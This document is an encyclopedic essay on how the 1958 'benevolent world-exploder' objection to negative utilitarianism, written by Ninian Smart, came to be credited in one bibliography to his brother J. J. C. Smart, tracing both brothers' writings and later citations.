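# The misattribution of the benevolent world-exploder objection to J. J. C. Smart

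## The 1958 objection and the two Smart brothers

The benevolent world-exploder is an imaginary ruler who painlessly destroys humanity to end its suffering. Roderick Ninian Smart, a British scholar of religion, introduced the figure in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), a two-page note in the philosophy journal *Mind*. The note objects to negative utilitarianism, the view that the sole ultimate moral aim is to minimise suffering. An entry in Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography wrongly credits the note to J. J. C. Smart, Ninian's elder brother and a prominent utilitarian. J. J. C. Smart later repeated the argument and, in a 1989 chapter also titled *Negative Utilitarianism*, named Ninian as its source.

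### Ninian and Jack

Ninian Smart (1927–2001) studied classics and philosophy at Oxford but made his career in the study of religion. Who Was Who in Indology's *SMART, Ninian* lists him as Lecturer in History and Philosophy of Religion at the University of London from 1956 to 1961, and Stoeber's encyclopedia entry *Smart, Roderick Ninian* specifies King's College, which is part of that university. He then held a chair of theology at Birmingham, and in 1967 he became the founding Professor of Religious Studies at Lancaster. The University of California's *Roderick Ninian Smart*, a memorial by his colleague Richard Hecht, adds that he taught at Santa Barbara from 1976. Stoeber lists more than two dozen of his books, starting with *Reasons and Faiths* in the same year as the *Mind* note, and judging by their titles, none is about utilitarianism.

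John Jamieson Carswell Smart (1920–2012), usually called Jack, was the philosopher of the family. Jackson (1998), in *Smart, John Jamieson Carswell (1920–2012)*, credits him with early and influential advocacy of the theory that mental states are brain states, and with a major role in defending act utilitarianism. Obituaries Australia defines act utilitarianism as the view that the right act is whichever available act would produce the most happiness or, better, has the greatest expectation of doing so. Smart wrote on the subject in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956), two years before his brother's note. His half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with Bernard Williams, has a section headed "Negative utilitarianism".

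The *Mind* note is signed "R N. Smart, University of London". The initials and the address fit Ninian, not Jack. The University of Adelaide's *J.J.C. Smart* (2013) records that Jack held the Hughes chair of philosophy in Adelaide from 1950 to 1972.

The brothers are harder to tell apart by surname and date alone. In April 1959 the journal *Analysis* published J. J. C. Smart's "Professor Ziff on robots" (pp. 117–118) and Ninian's "Robots incorporated" (pp. 119–120), both replies to an article by Paul Ziff on the feelings of robots. The online catalogue PhilArchive dates both replies to 1958, the year that volume of the journal began, so "Smart 1958" could refer to either brother there. Titles can be ambiguous too, since PhilArchive's record for "Negative Utilitarianism" lists four different pieces with that title, two of them by Smarts. Such overlaps plausibly mislead people, though nothing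 shows that they caused any particular error.

The brothers knew each other's work well. In a memorial article on Jack, Chadha and colleagues recall that he read everything Ninian wrote, though he did not think much of it was true.

### Popper's proposal

The note criticized a suggestion about ethics that the philosopher of science Karl Popper had made in two endnotes to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Popper wanted to replace the utilitarian formula "Maximize happiness" with "Minimize suffering" or, at greater length, "The least amount of avoidable suffering for all". He argued that suffering and happiness are not morally symmetrical, because a person in pain makes a direct appeal for help, while a person who is doing well anyway makes no similar appeal for more happiness. He also objected that the utilitarian formula treats pain as a negative quantity of pleasure. In his view,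 pleasure cannot outweigh pain, and one person's pleasure certainly cannot outweigh another's pain.

Popper did not offer "Minimize suffering" as a complete moral theory. He called it a fundamental principle of public policy, "admittedly not the only one", and listed it alongside two others. The first was tolerance towards everyone who is not intolerant and does not spread intolerance. The second was the fight against tyranny, by which he meant protecting the other principles through laws and institutions rather than relying on the benevolence of people in power. He thought that "Maximize happiness", by contrast, was apt to produce a benevolent dictatorship. Ninian Smart's example against Popper's own principle would also involve a benevolent figure, the world-exploder.

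The note isolates the suffering formula, names it negative utilitarianism ("NU" for short), and discusses what would follow if people acted on it. Simon Knutsson's *The World Destruction Argument* (2017) defines the theories precisely enough to answer that question. According to negative utilitarianism, an act is right if and only if it results in no more total suffering than any other available act, regardless of happiness. Classical utilitarianism, which Knutsson calls "traditional", gives happiness and suffering equal weight, so an act is right if and only if its resulting total happiness minus total suffering is at least as great as that of any other available act.

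### The ruler's weapon

Suppose that a ruler controls a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. If the ruler doesn't use it on a given day, there will be some suffering before everyone alive that day has died naturally. Ninian Smart calls this empirically certain, and it is hard to disagree. Using the weapon is therefore certain to leave less suffering than any alternative, so under NU the ruler has a duty to use it. Yet we would regard the act as wicked, so NU gives the wrong answer.

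The argument works even if life is good on balance and most people suffer little. A single future toothache would be enough, because under NU no amount of happiness can outweigh it. The words "instantly" and "painlessly" rule out suffering from the killing itself, and because everybody dies at once, nobody is left to grieve.

The weapon as first described kills only human beings, and Knutsson points out that human extinction could leave room for more suffering wild animals. A negative utilitarian who counts animals might therefore have a reason not to use it. Ninian Smart removes this small gap in the objection when he later writes of a "world-exploder", whom he imagines as the saviour of the animals as well.

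The note does not argue at length for the remaining judgement, that the act is wicked, but it does suggest that a utilitarian could defend it by pointing to the enjoyment and happiness that many of the destroyed lives would probably have contained. The invented totals that follow illustrate this defence. They are in arbitrary units and cover the rest of everyone's life.

| Ruler's choice | Happiness (H) | Suffering (S) | H minus S |
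|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the weapon alone | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Use the weapon | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A negative utilitarian compares only the figures in the suffering column and concludes that the ruler must use the weapon, because 0 is less than 40. A classical utilitarian uses the last column, where 60 is more than 0, and concludes that the ruler must not. If happiness were raised to 1,000 and suffering cut to 1, the negative utilitarian would still reach the same verdict, though it would look stranger.

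The classical theory's better answer depends on the numbers, though. If happiness in the top row were 30 instead of 100, the balance would be minus 10, and classical utilitarianism would also imply that the ruler should use the weapon. Knutsson makes a related point with cases of replacement. Suppose the ruler can either leave everyone alone or kill everyone and replace them with new beings whose lives will contain 130 units of happiness and 60 of suffering. Classical utilitarianism now recommends the killing, because the balance rises from 60 to 70, while negative utilitarianism forbids it, because suffering rises from 40 to 60. Knutsson concludes that arguments of this kind are at least as persuasive against the classical theory as against the negative one. This seems a fair reply to anyone who uses the ruler case to choose between the two theories, but it doesn't make the negative theory's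 own verdict more attractive.

In a footnote, Ninian Smart also suggests a reason against destruction that has little to do with utilitarianism. He wonders whether conscious experience is so remarkable in itself that it would be wrong to deprive the unborn of it. He admits that the metaphysics of this feeling are odd and doesn't develop the idea further.

Knutsson calls the general objection the "world destruction argument" and says that the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius made a version of it in 1955. The 1958 note gave the English formulation.

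### Murder and abortion

Ninian Smart then turns from the destruction of the human race to the killing of individuals. Negative utilitarianism implies that killing someone painlessly would benefit them by sparing them all future suffering. He considers what a negative utilitarian could say against murder. The victim's family might grieve or lose the income they lived on, and a society with no rule against killing might become chaotic and miserable.

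He thinks none of this rescues the theory. If death is a benefit, grief on the victim's behalf is irrational. To limit chaos and lost income, the state could control murder by licensing it, or permit the painless killing of unwanted children, as people do with unwanted kittens. Abortion would also be right if medicine found a harmless method. Killing would not even have to be entirely painless, because the illness and toothache ahead of most people usually far outweigh the brief misery of a knife in the back.

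The point about grief is the weakest of these. Irrational grief is still suffering, so a theory that counts all suffering has to count it. A negative utilitarian could therefore consistently object to many murders. The ruler's weapon is the better example because it leaves no mourners and no society to fall into disorder.

### Does the argument reach Popper?

Ninian Smart saw that his example "does not quite work as it stands" against Popper. Popper's two other principles, shortened in the note to "Tolerate the tolerant" and "No tyranny", seem to rule the weapon out, because a ruler who kills everyone without asking them is presumably both intolerant and a tyrant.

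His reply has two parts. He first denies that the additional principles are basic in the way that NU is, because they have a straightforward justification of their own. Tyranny, for instance, leads to misery in the long run even if it is benevolent for a generation. But this argument against tyranny depends on long-run suffering, so it doesn't apply when the tyrant is about to end the world.

The fallback is to treat all three principles as equal. They then conflict over whether to use the weapon, and Ninian Smart holds that anyone who takes negative utilitarianism seriously should let it override the others.

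The point about the long run is clever, and it works against someone who values tolerance and freedom only as ways of preventing misery. It is less clear that Popper was such a person. His remark that all moral urgency has its basis in the urgency of suffering helps the note, because it makes suffering sound like the foundation of everything else. But he also asks people to respect the moral decisions of others as long as those decisions do not conflict with tolerance, and he gives no sign that this respect is only a means to less pain. Nor does he say that minimising suffering takes priority when his principles conflict. The fallback therefore assumes much of what it needs to show. The argument is strong against negative utilitarianism as a complete theory but much weaker against Popper, whose endnotes suggested the theory.

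### Why the author sounds like a utilitarian

Ninian Smart finds NU unconvincing wherever the ending of life is at stake. He writes that "positive utilitarianism", his name for the principle of maximising happiness, "does better in these matters". He adds that the positive principle already deals with many of the same evils. Torture, for example, tends to make its victims less happy, so anyone who aims at happiness has a reason to oppose it. He allows NU one advantage as a conservative political principle, which is that people agree more readily about evils than about goods.

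Without its signature, the note could easily pass for a utilitarian's defence of the standard theory against a new rival. Knutsson observes that people who make the argument usually have some sympathy for classical utilitarianism, and he lists J. J. C. Smart among those who endorsed it. But Ninian Smart never says in the note that he accepts positive utilitarianism. He says that utilitarians "might defend" the judgement against the ruler by appealing to happiness, and he found the thought in his footnote about conscious experience hard to fit into a utilitarian pattern. Preferring one theory to another on questions of killing is a much smaller commitment than the general defence of act-utilitarianism for which his brother was famous.

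## What J. J. C. Smart wrote about the argument

J. J. C. Smart discussed his brother's argument in print at least twice, and he named Ninian both times. The shorter discussion is section 5 of his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973), three paragraphs headed "Negative utilitarianism". The longer one is a twelve-page chapter in a 1989 volume honouring the philosopher John Watkins. Jack went beyond the 1958 note, and the brothers differ on one point about Popper.

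### The passage of 1973

Jack begins by interpreting "suffering" in Popper's formula as misery that involves actual pain, because the doctrine would become unclear if the word covered mere unhappiness. His example is founding a university, which people do partly for the happiness of understanding the world. That aim could also be described as removing the unhappiness of ignorance. If such descriptions count, "Minimize suffering" comes to require much the same things as "Maximize happiness". Ninian doesn't raise this difficulty in his note.

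Jack then turns to the theory that minimising misery is the sole ultimate principle. He thinks it is a possible theory, but one with "some very curious consequences", and he credits "my brother, R. N. Smart" with pointing them out, citing *Mind* in a footnote. His example is that a negative utilitarian would arguably have to favour exterminating the human race. He retells almost nothing of his brother's story, leaving out the weapon and the instant, painless killing, and he mentions the ruler only as a "tyrannical but benevolent world exploder".

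Jack's verdict is also milder than that of Ninian, who called the destruction wicked and counted that against the theory. Jack only doubts that negative utilitarianism will attract many people, and he allows that someone might accept it in spite of its consequences. This fits the non-cognitivism he assumes at the start of the essay, on which ultimate moral principles express attitudes or feelings rather than report facts that could be proved. On this view, a repellent consequence can put people off a principle but can't show that it is false. For the same reason, Jack doesn't try to prove his own utilitarianism.

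Jack adds that the tyrant "would prevent infinite future misery", which goes beyond the note. Ninian needed to count only the suffering that people alive on the day of destruction would otherwise have faced. The word "infinite" is also hard to reconcile with the next section of Jack's essay, where he says that consequences do not stretch into infinity, because all sentient life on earth will eventually die out. Jack argues there that most of us can ignore the very remote effects of our acts, because we can assume that they fade like ripples on a pond. He briefly mentions someone "in a position to end human life altogether", who can't make that assumption, whichever form of utilitarianism they hold.

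### Popper and the rule of thumb

The brothers disagree about Popper's other two principles, tolerance of the tolerant and resistance to tyranny. Ninian had justified resisting tyranny by the misery it causes in the long run. Jack finds it hard to see how anyone could deduce either principle from negative utilitarianism, since a negative utilitarian would approve of a tyrant who blew up the world.

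Ninian had also noticed this exception, but he used it to argue that the principle against tyranny could not save Popper from the objection. Jack treats it as evidence about what Popper believed. If minimising suffering sometimes favours tyranny, a principle that always opposes tyranny must have another basis, and a person who holds both principles is not a negative utilitarian. Jack concludes that Popper is probably not a utilitarian of any kind. This inference depends on whether Popper meant opposition to tyranny as a principle in its own right, because a negative utilitarian could still oppose tyranny as a generally reliable rule. Popper did list it as a separate principle, so Jack's reading seems the better one.

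Smart still keeps part of Popper's proposal. He thinks the advice to worry about removing misery rather than about promoting happiness has much to recommend it as a "subordinate rule of thumb". One reason is that we can usually do most for other people by relieving their miseries. Another is that people agree more easily about evils than about goods. The utilitarians Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill might disagree about whether poetry is better than pushpin, a children's game, but they would agree that an occasional visit to the dentist is better than chronic toothache.

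Ninian made the point about agreement. Jack placed the advice within classical utilitarianism and defended it mainly on the ground that relieving misery is efficient. Fricke (2002), in *Verschiedene Versionen des negativen Utilitarismus*, a survey of forms of negative utilitarianism, cites Jack for this practical reading and Ninian for the objection about killing. Fricke argues that a merely practical priority does not make a theory distinct from classical utilitarianism. A classical utilitarian can usually put suffering first and still make an exception when a small pain would bring someone else great happiness. Jack could accept this, since he offered the rule as a guide for utilitarians and rejected negative utilitarianism as a theory.

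### The edition of 1961

The 1973 essay revises Jack Smart's monograph *An outline of a system of utilitarian ethics* (1961), which Melbourne University Press published on behalf of the University of Adelaide. If the monograph already contained the passage, Jack credited Ninian within three years of the original note. The monograph's opening paragraphs reappear word for word in 1973, but the section on negative utilitarianism may not have been there, because Jack changed the text between the two editions. In the later one, he answers a comment that Charles Landesman published on the monograph in 1964, and he cites the 1966 edition of *The Open Society* in the section on negative utilitarianism. The earliest secure date for the passage is therefore 1973.

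### The symposium and the chapter of 1989

In *Symposium* (1963), published by the Aristotelian Society, the philosophers H. B. Acton and John Watkins each wrote a paper on negative utilitarianism. Jack's 1989 chapter for Watkins, *Negative Utilitarianism*, begins with that exchange. He praises Watkins's paper and says that both men rejected a form of utilitarianism which "my brother Ninian Smart" had extracted from some of Popper's remarks. Jack thus credits Ninian with formulating both the theory and the objection to it.

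Jack is now firmer about Popper. He appeals to the principle of charity, the rule that one should not read an author as holding a foolish view when a better reading is available. He writes that Popper would have been "singularly muddle headed" if he had been a negative utilitarian and also held the two additional principles. Jack acknowledges that Ninian had himself remarked on those principles.

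According to *Benevolens vastator mundi* (Dimakopoulos, 2021), Watkins had observed that even if the whole animal kingdom perished with humanity, life could develop again from one surviving amoeba. The new life might be worse off than the old, in which case the world-exploder would have solved nothing. To be safe, the ruler would have to remove every possibility of life, which is beyond anyone's power. This is a real difficulty for Ninian's claim that the weapon is bound to diminish suffering, because negative utilitarianism counts suffering whenever it occurs. But anyone using the thought experiment can always imagine a more thorough weapon.

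In 1989 Jack defended his brother against Watkins's point that sentient life could evolve again. The journal version of *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson 2019) cites both Watkins and Jack for this idea, but it is not Jack's own. Dimakopoulos finds Jack's defence unconvincing because there may be life elsewhere in the universe that the ruler cannot reach.

That reply looks weaker than Watkins's original objection. Negative utilitarianism compares the acts available to the ruler, and suffering that nobody can affect is the same whichever act the ruler chooses. Suppose, with invented figures, that the weapon would prevent 40 units of suffering on earth while 500 units remain out of reach. Using it would leave 500 units instead of 540, so the theory still implies that the ruler should use the weapon. Distant life makes a difference only if human survival would change how much it suffers.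 Knutsson mentions possibilities of this kind, including that surviving humans might one day reduce suffering in other parts of the universe, and notes that they might also spread it there.

Pablo Stafforini's bibliography includes an AI-generated abstract of the *Negative Utilitarianism* chapter. According to the abstract, Jack again treats the relief of suffering as a rule of thumb, now for public policy, and argues that moral principles express attitudes and are not hypotheses that an unwelcome implication could falsify. The abstract is weak evidence for the chapter's details because it was generated automatically, but both points agree with what he wrote in 1973.

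### Schopenhauer and the classical utilitarian

In the 1989 chapter, Jack also wrote that a classical utilitarian could destroy the world only if they were a pessimist like the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer, who believed that sentient beings are inevitably, or at least mostly, "more miserable than happy". Ninian had hinted at this condition when he appealed to the happiness in many of the lives destroyed, and Jack made it explicit.

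Knutsson objects that the condition is too strong. Classical utilitarianism can imply that killing everyone is right even if the beings who now exist are not more miserable than happy, and without anything close to Schopenhauer's pessimism being true. To take an invented example, suppose a world has ten beings. Nine will each have two more units of happiness than of suffering, and the tenth will have 30 more units of suffering than of happiness. Most of them will be more happy than miserable, but the net total is 18 minus 30, or minus 12. Classical utilitarianism implies that someone who could painlessly end this world, and had no better option, ought to do so. The theory also favours destruction if everyone alive today is happy but later generations will be miserable enough to outweigh that happiness.

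A looser version of Jack's claim still holds. A classical utilitarian who would destroy the world and put nothing in its place must believe that the future holds more suffering than happiness in total, a belief Jack evidently considered eccentric. A ruler who would replace everyone with new and happier beings needs no such belief, but is no longer simply a world-exploder.

Knutsson thinks the argument has considerable merit once animals are counted, and Jack Smart's definition of act utilitarianism allowed that the welfare of all sentient beings might matter. Knutsson cites ratings of the lives of American farm animals, on a scale from minus 10 to 10, by the agricultural economist F. Bailey Norwood and the animal welfare expert Sara Shields. Norwood rated the lives of caged laying hens at minus 8 and Shields at minus 7. Such judgements can be bleak, but they are also uncertain, since Norwood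 rated the lives of chickens raised for meat at 3 and Shields at minus 8.

### What the wording can show

The brothers gave the imaginary ruler slightly different names.

| Text | Name for the ruler |
|---|---|
| Ninian Smart, 1958 | "benevolent world-exploder" |
| J. J. C. Smart, 1973 | "tyrannical but benevolent world exploder" |
| J. J. C. Smart, 1989 | "benevolent world exploder" |

Ninian hyphenates "world-exploder" all three times he uses it in *Negative Utilitarianism*. Jack omits the hyphen in 1973, and it is also missing from the sentence about Schopenhauer as Knutsson quotes it. A later author who writes "world exploder" might therefore have taken the phrase from Jack, but this is very weak evidence, because copy editors and people quoting from memory add and remove hyphens.

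The phrase "tyrannical but benevolent" is a better clue. Ninian applies both adjectives to the ruler but never in that phrase, so an author who uses it has probably seen the 1973 passage or a quotation from it. The details of the story are even more useful. An author who describes a ruler with a weapon that kills instantly and painlessly must have used Ninian's note or some other retelling, because the 1973 passage doesn't contain all those details. Omitting them proves little, since an author may just have shortened the story.

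Some overlaps are insignificant, such as the mention of toothache in both Ninian's note and Jack's section on negative utilitarianism. Jack also mentions toothache and dentists elsewhere in the essay, when discussing other subjects. Even a definite match could show only where an author found the words. Someone who took the phrase from Jack's book would have found the point credited to "my brother" in the same sentence, and the name R. N. Smart earlier in the paragraph.

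### Why the brothers are easy to confuse

Confusion is thus more likely to begin with an incomplete reference than with a careful reading of Jack's own words, because the brothers share a surname and both used the title "Negative utilitarianism". Jack used it for a section heading in 1973 and for his 1989 chapter, where it probably echoes the title of the symposium he was discussing. A reference that gives only "Smart" and the title could mean either brother, and a person who has to supply the initials may well choose those of the famous utilitarian.

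Jack's book was also reprinted often, reaching its 27th printing in 2008, and many more people have probably read his three paragraphs than have looked up his brother's two-page note in *Mind*. A reader who remembers the argument from the book could easily forget that Jack attributed it to his brother. All of this is conjecture, even as an explanation of the bibliography entry that lists the 1958 *Negative Utilitarianism* under J. J. C. Smart.

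Textbook reprints are a less likely cause of the misattribution than they might seem. Gensler, Spurgin and Swindal's student anthology *Ethics* (2004) reprints a shortened version of Jack's essay under the title "Defending Utilitarianism". This version goes straight from average and total happiness to the rightness of actions, omitting both the world-exploder and the credit to Ninian. Students who read only the anthology would learn to associate Jack with utilitarianism without meeting the argument.

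## Where the wrong brother is credited, and who gets it right

Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography lists J. J. C. Smart as the author of *Negative Utilitarianism* and gives the source as *Mind*, vol. 67, no. 268, 1958, pp. 542–543, which is where Ninian's note appeared. The error was still there in June 2026. It is the only clear case found, so it doesn't show that the mistake is common.

Citing Jack as someone who repeated or endorsed the argument is correct, but saying that he invented it would be wrong. A citation of "Smart" without initials is ambiguous unless another detail shows which brother is meant.

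### The bibliography entry

Stafforini's entry is certainly about Ninian's note. The abstract, which the site labels as AI-generated, mentions the ruler's weapon and the principles "Tolerate the tolerant" and "No tyranny", all of which come from the note. It calls the writer only "the author", so readers can't tell from it that the name above it is wrong. The entry also includes an image of the note's first page, but Ninian's signature is at the end of the note, so someone who checked only that image could easily miss it.

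The same bibliography correctly lists Jack's 1989 chapter, *Negative Utilitarianism*, under J. J. C. Smart. A reader who trusted both entries would think that Jack published the objection in 1958 and returned to it 31 years later, and would then be puzzled to find Jack crediting his brother in the later work. The entries don't explicitly name Jack as the argument's inventor, but the wrong name on the 1958 note implies that he was. There is no evidence of where the error came from, or that any other author has copied it.

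The PhilArchive catalogue's record for the 1989 chapter, *Negative Utilitarianism*, links to an author profile for Jack Smart and lists the 1958 note separately under R. N. Smart. The note's title, journal, volume, year and pages match those in Stafforini's entry, where only the author's initials need correcting.

### A misprint in Jack's initials

Another catalogue error looks similar but is less harmful. Communities of Dialogue, a website about Russian and Ukrainian émigrés in Prague, gives the author as "J C C Smart" in both its record and its full citation for the 1989 chapter *Negative Utilitarianism*. The Central and East European Society for Phenomenology and the *Newsletter of Phenomenology* print the same initials in their records for the chapter.

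All three records have the same abstract, which also misspells the philosopher H. B. Acton's name as "Action". A related catalogue reproduces the abstract, but its citation for *Negative Utilitarianism* has no author and begins with a comma. The sites probably share one underlying record, so their errors should not be counted as independent.

Neither brother had the initials J. C. C., and the abstract mentions "my brother Ninian Smart", which rules out Ninian as the author. The record therefore credits the right brother but gets one initial wrong. The main risk is that someone searching for J. J. C. Smart will miss the chapter.

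### Citing Jack alone

The closest any known work comes to crediting Jack with the argument's origin is a footnote in Chao's *Negative Average Preference Utilitarianism* (2012). Chao writes that the usual criticism of negative utilitarianism is that the best way to minimise suffering would be to destroy the whole world, and the footnote to that sentence cites only page 29 of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. The bibliography also omits Ninian's note.

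Chao's citation is accurate, since Jack's half of the book contains the criticism, but it is incomplete because Chao doesn't say who first made it. Someone who read only the footnote might conclude that the argument was Jack's own, although the passage names Ninian.

Chao's example of world destruction is the instant detonation of 100 nuclear bombs. This is closer to Ninian's weapon than to anything in Jack's passage, but it is poor evidence that Chao had read the note, because anyone who wants to leave the pain of dying out of the example will make the killing instant.

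Chao replies to the objection by counting frustrated preferences instead of suffering. People who die instantly feel nothing, but most of them wanted to go on living, and their deaths frustrate that preference. Chao accepts that a negative utilitarian must still weigh this frustration against what would occur if the world continued. This reason against using the weapon could therefore be outweighed, because a long future might contain far more frustrated preferences than the destruction would cause. Chao favours a theory that minimises the average frustration per person, partly because minimising the total would rule out having children in nearly every case.

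### Surnames without initials

The blog essay *Is it possible to defend negative utilitarianism against Smart’s attack?* (2014) uses only the surname in its title and text, citing "Smart; 1958". Its reference list correctly names "Smart, R.N." and adds "University of London", the affiliation under Ninian's signature.

The essay proposes that negative utilitarians should minimise harm instead of suffering. Death can harm people by taking away their opportunities, even if they feel nothing, so the ruler would no longer have an obvious duty to kill everyone. This weakens the objection, but if losing future happiness counts as a harm, then happiness matters after all, and the revised theory is much closer to the positive utilitarianism that Ninian thought did better on questions of life and death.

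In a critique of an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, Knutsson (2016) also writes just "Smart (1958)", but he identifies the note by adding that it coined the term "negative utilitarianism" and presented the most discussed argument against the view. David Heyd's *Genethics* (1992) cites "Smart 1958, 542–543", and the page numbers identify the note. Without such details, the surname and year would not be enough to tell the brothers apart, as their articles on robots show.

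Joseph Mendola wrote more loosely in 1990 that negative utilitarianism was familiar from the work of Popper and "the Smart brothers". A reader could take the brothers for supporters of a theory that both of them rejected, though Mendola doesn't credit one with the other's work.

Knutsson says that applied and interdisciplinary writings also often mention the argument, such as an article on psychiatric ethics by Robertson, Morris and Walter (2007) and one on the risks of bioengineering by Baum and Wilson (2013). Readers in those fields may be less likely to know that there were two philosophers called Smart, which is a reason for authors to include the initials but not evidence that either article names the wrong brother.

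### Works that separate the brothers

Several authors cite both brothers and describe each one's role correctly. Fricke did so in 2002. David Pearce, a defender of negative utilitarianism, did so in *The Pinprick Argument* (2005), which appears on a website of BLTC Research, a project that advocates abolishing suffering through biotechnology. Ord did so in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013). The latest is Tabatabaei (2026), in *From The Decrease of Suffering to The Destruction of The World*, a Persian article with a long English abstract.

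| Work | Source it gives for the objection | What it cites J. J. C. Smart for |
|---|---|---|
| Fricke, 2002 | R. N. Smart, 1958 | Treating the relief of suffering as a practical priority |
| BLTC Research, 2005 | R. N. Smart, 1958, "the classic rebuttal" | Further reading: "see also" the 1973 book |
| *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, 2013 | R. N. Smart | Making "the same argument" in the 1973 book |
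| Knutsson, 2019 | Ingemar Hedenius, 1955, and R. N. Smart, 1958 | Endorsing the argument |
| Tabatabaei, 2026 | Ninian Smart, 1958 | Supporting the argument later and answering a critic |

Ord is the most explicit about the relationship, introducing Jack as "the brother of R. N." He doesn't mention that Jack had credited Ninian, but a reader of the essay is unlikely to confuse the two. Knutsson's critique, which faults Ord for overlooking relevant literature, including philosophers who have supported forms of negative utilitarianism, is less clear about which Smart it means, citing only "Smart (1958)".

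Other works cite Ninian alone, which is also correct. In a 1989 volume on ethics, the philosopher Mario Bunge cited "R. N. Smart 1958" when he objected that the quickest way to put negative utilitarianism into practice would be to exterminate humankind. BLTC Research's *Apocalypse Now?* cites the note for the objection that blowing up the world would be the easiest way to abolish suffering. Dimakopoulos puts R. N. Smart's name in the subtitle of his article.

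### Knutsson and the Swedish precedent

Knutsson gives the fullest account of who made the argument and who accepted it. In the 2019 article he writes that "An English formulation followed in 1958 by R. N. Smart", and he names J. J. C. Smart first among the philosophers who have endorsed the argument. He also lists Bunge, Heyd, Ord and the Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, but adds in a footnote that Heyd writes about collective suicide and abstaining from procreation, not about killing others, and that Tännsjö only appears to endorse the argument.

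Knutsson also cites Jack's 1973 essay for the point that utilitarians can defend a killing that their theory seems to require by saying that it may be less objectionable than the alternatives. He cites Jack's 1989 chapter for the remark about Schopenhauer. Knutsson gives the initials each time, and his reference list has one entry for Ninian and two for Jack, so it is always clear which brother he means.

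Knutsson credits the correct brother in his citations but does not mention that other people confuse the two. His article is free to read, and he keeps another version with the same attributions on his website, so anyone unsure of the authorship can easily check.

He specifies an English formulation because Hedenius had published a Swedish version earlier, in the book *Fyra dygder* (1955). Hedenius raised the problem against his own moral theory, not in reply to Popper. As Knutsson describes it, that theory gave weight to both happiness and suffering but held that no amount of good could counterbalance certain evils. Hedenius also valued things other than well-being, so he was not strictly a utilitarian.

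The objection works a little differently against a theory of this kind. Hedenius could reply that happiness makes up for a future toothache, so the argument against him has to appeal to evils that nothing can outweigh. If extreme torture is such an evil, and some people will suffer it as long as humanity survives, then a painless end to humanity could still be the better result on his theory.

Ninian was therefore not the first to make this general type of argument, although he introduced the ruler with the weapon. In the footnotes to his note, Ninian cites only Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, so they give no sign that he knew of Hedenius's book. Anyone who credited Jack with originating the argument would overlook two earlier authors.

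### What Tabatabaei credits to Jack

Tabatabaei names Ninian in the subtitle and describes Jack as his brother and a well-known utilitarian. He says the argument received more attention once Jack sympathised with it. That is plausible, given how many people have read Jack's book, but he gives no evidence for it.

The dating is also uncertain. Tabatabaei places Jack's support in 1961, citing pages 19–20 in one place and page 29 in another. His reference list describes the 1961 monograph as "reprinted in" the 1973 book, and Knutsson and Chao also locate the passage on page 29 of that book. The lower page numbers might be a slip, or they might come from the original monograph, which would mean that Jack had credited his brother by 1961. They make the earlier date somewhat more likely but don't settle it.

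Tabatabaei also reports a point that Jack did make. In the 1963 symposium, Acton argued that eliminating suffering differs from reducing it or reaching the least avoidable amount, and that Ninian had ignored the difference. Jack replied in 1989 that this was like saying that zero is not a number. Eliminating suffering is the furthest that anyone can reduce it.

Jack's reply seems right about the theory that Ninian attacked. If the ruler can bring suffering down to zero, then all of it is avoidable, and a theory on which only minimising suffering matters gives him no reason to leave any. Acton's distinction is more useful to Popper, who could appeal to his other principles as reasons for stopping short of zero.

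Tabatabaei's own argument is that people who focus only on reducing suffering can gradually be led to eliminate it by ending life. His examples include the mass suicide of the Heaven's Gate religious group and the deaths of more than 900 people at Jonestown, the commune that the preacher Jim Jones founded in Guyana. He concludes that negative utilitarianism needs additional safeguards, such as a right to life.

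These cases only weakly support the 1958 objection, because Ninian was asking what the theory implies, not what its followers would probably do. Tabatabaei also doesn't show that either group believed in negative utilitarianism, and he concedes that Jones's promises may have been insincere. The examples are better evidence for a separate worry, that promises of an end to suffering can persuade people to accept terrible things.

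Tabatabaei distinguishes between the brothers, but his references contain other mistakes. He cites page 286 for the passage about the ruler's weapon, but the note occupies pages 542–543. He also lists the Aristotelian Society's symposium as *Utilitarianism: A critical examination*, published by Routledge.
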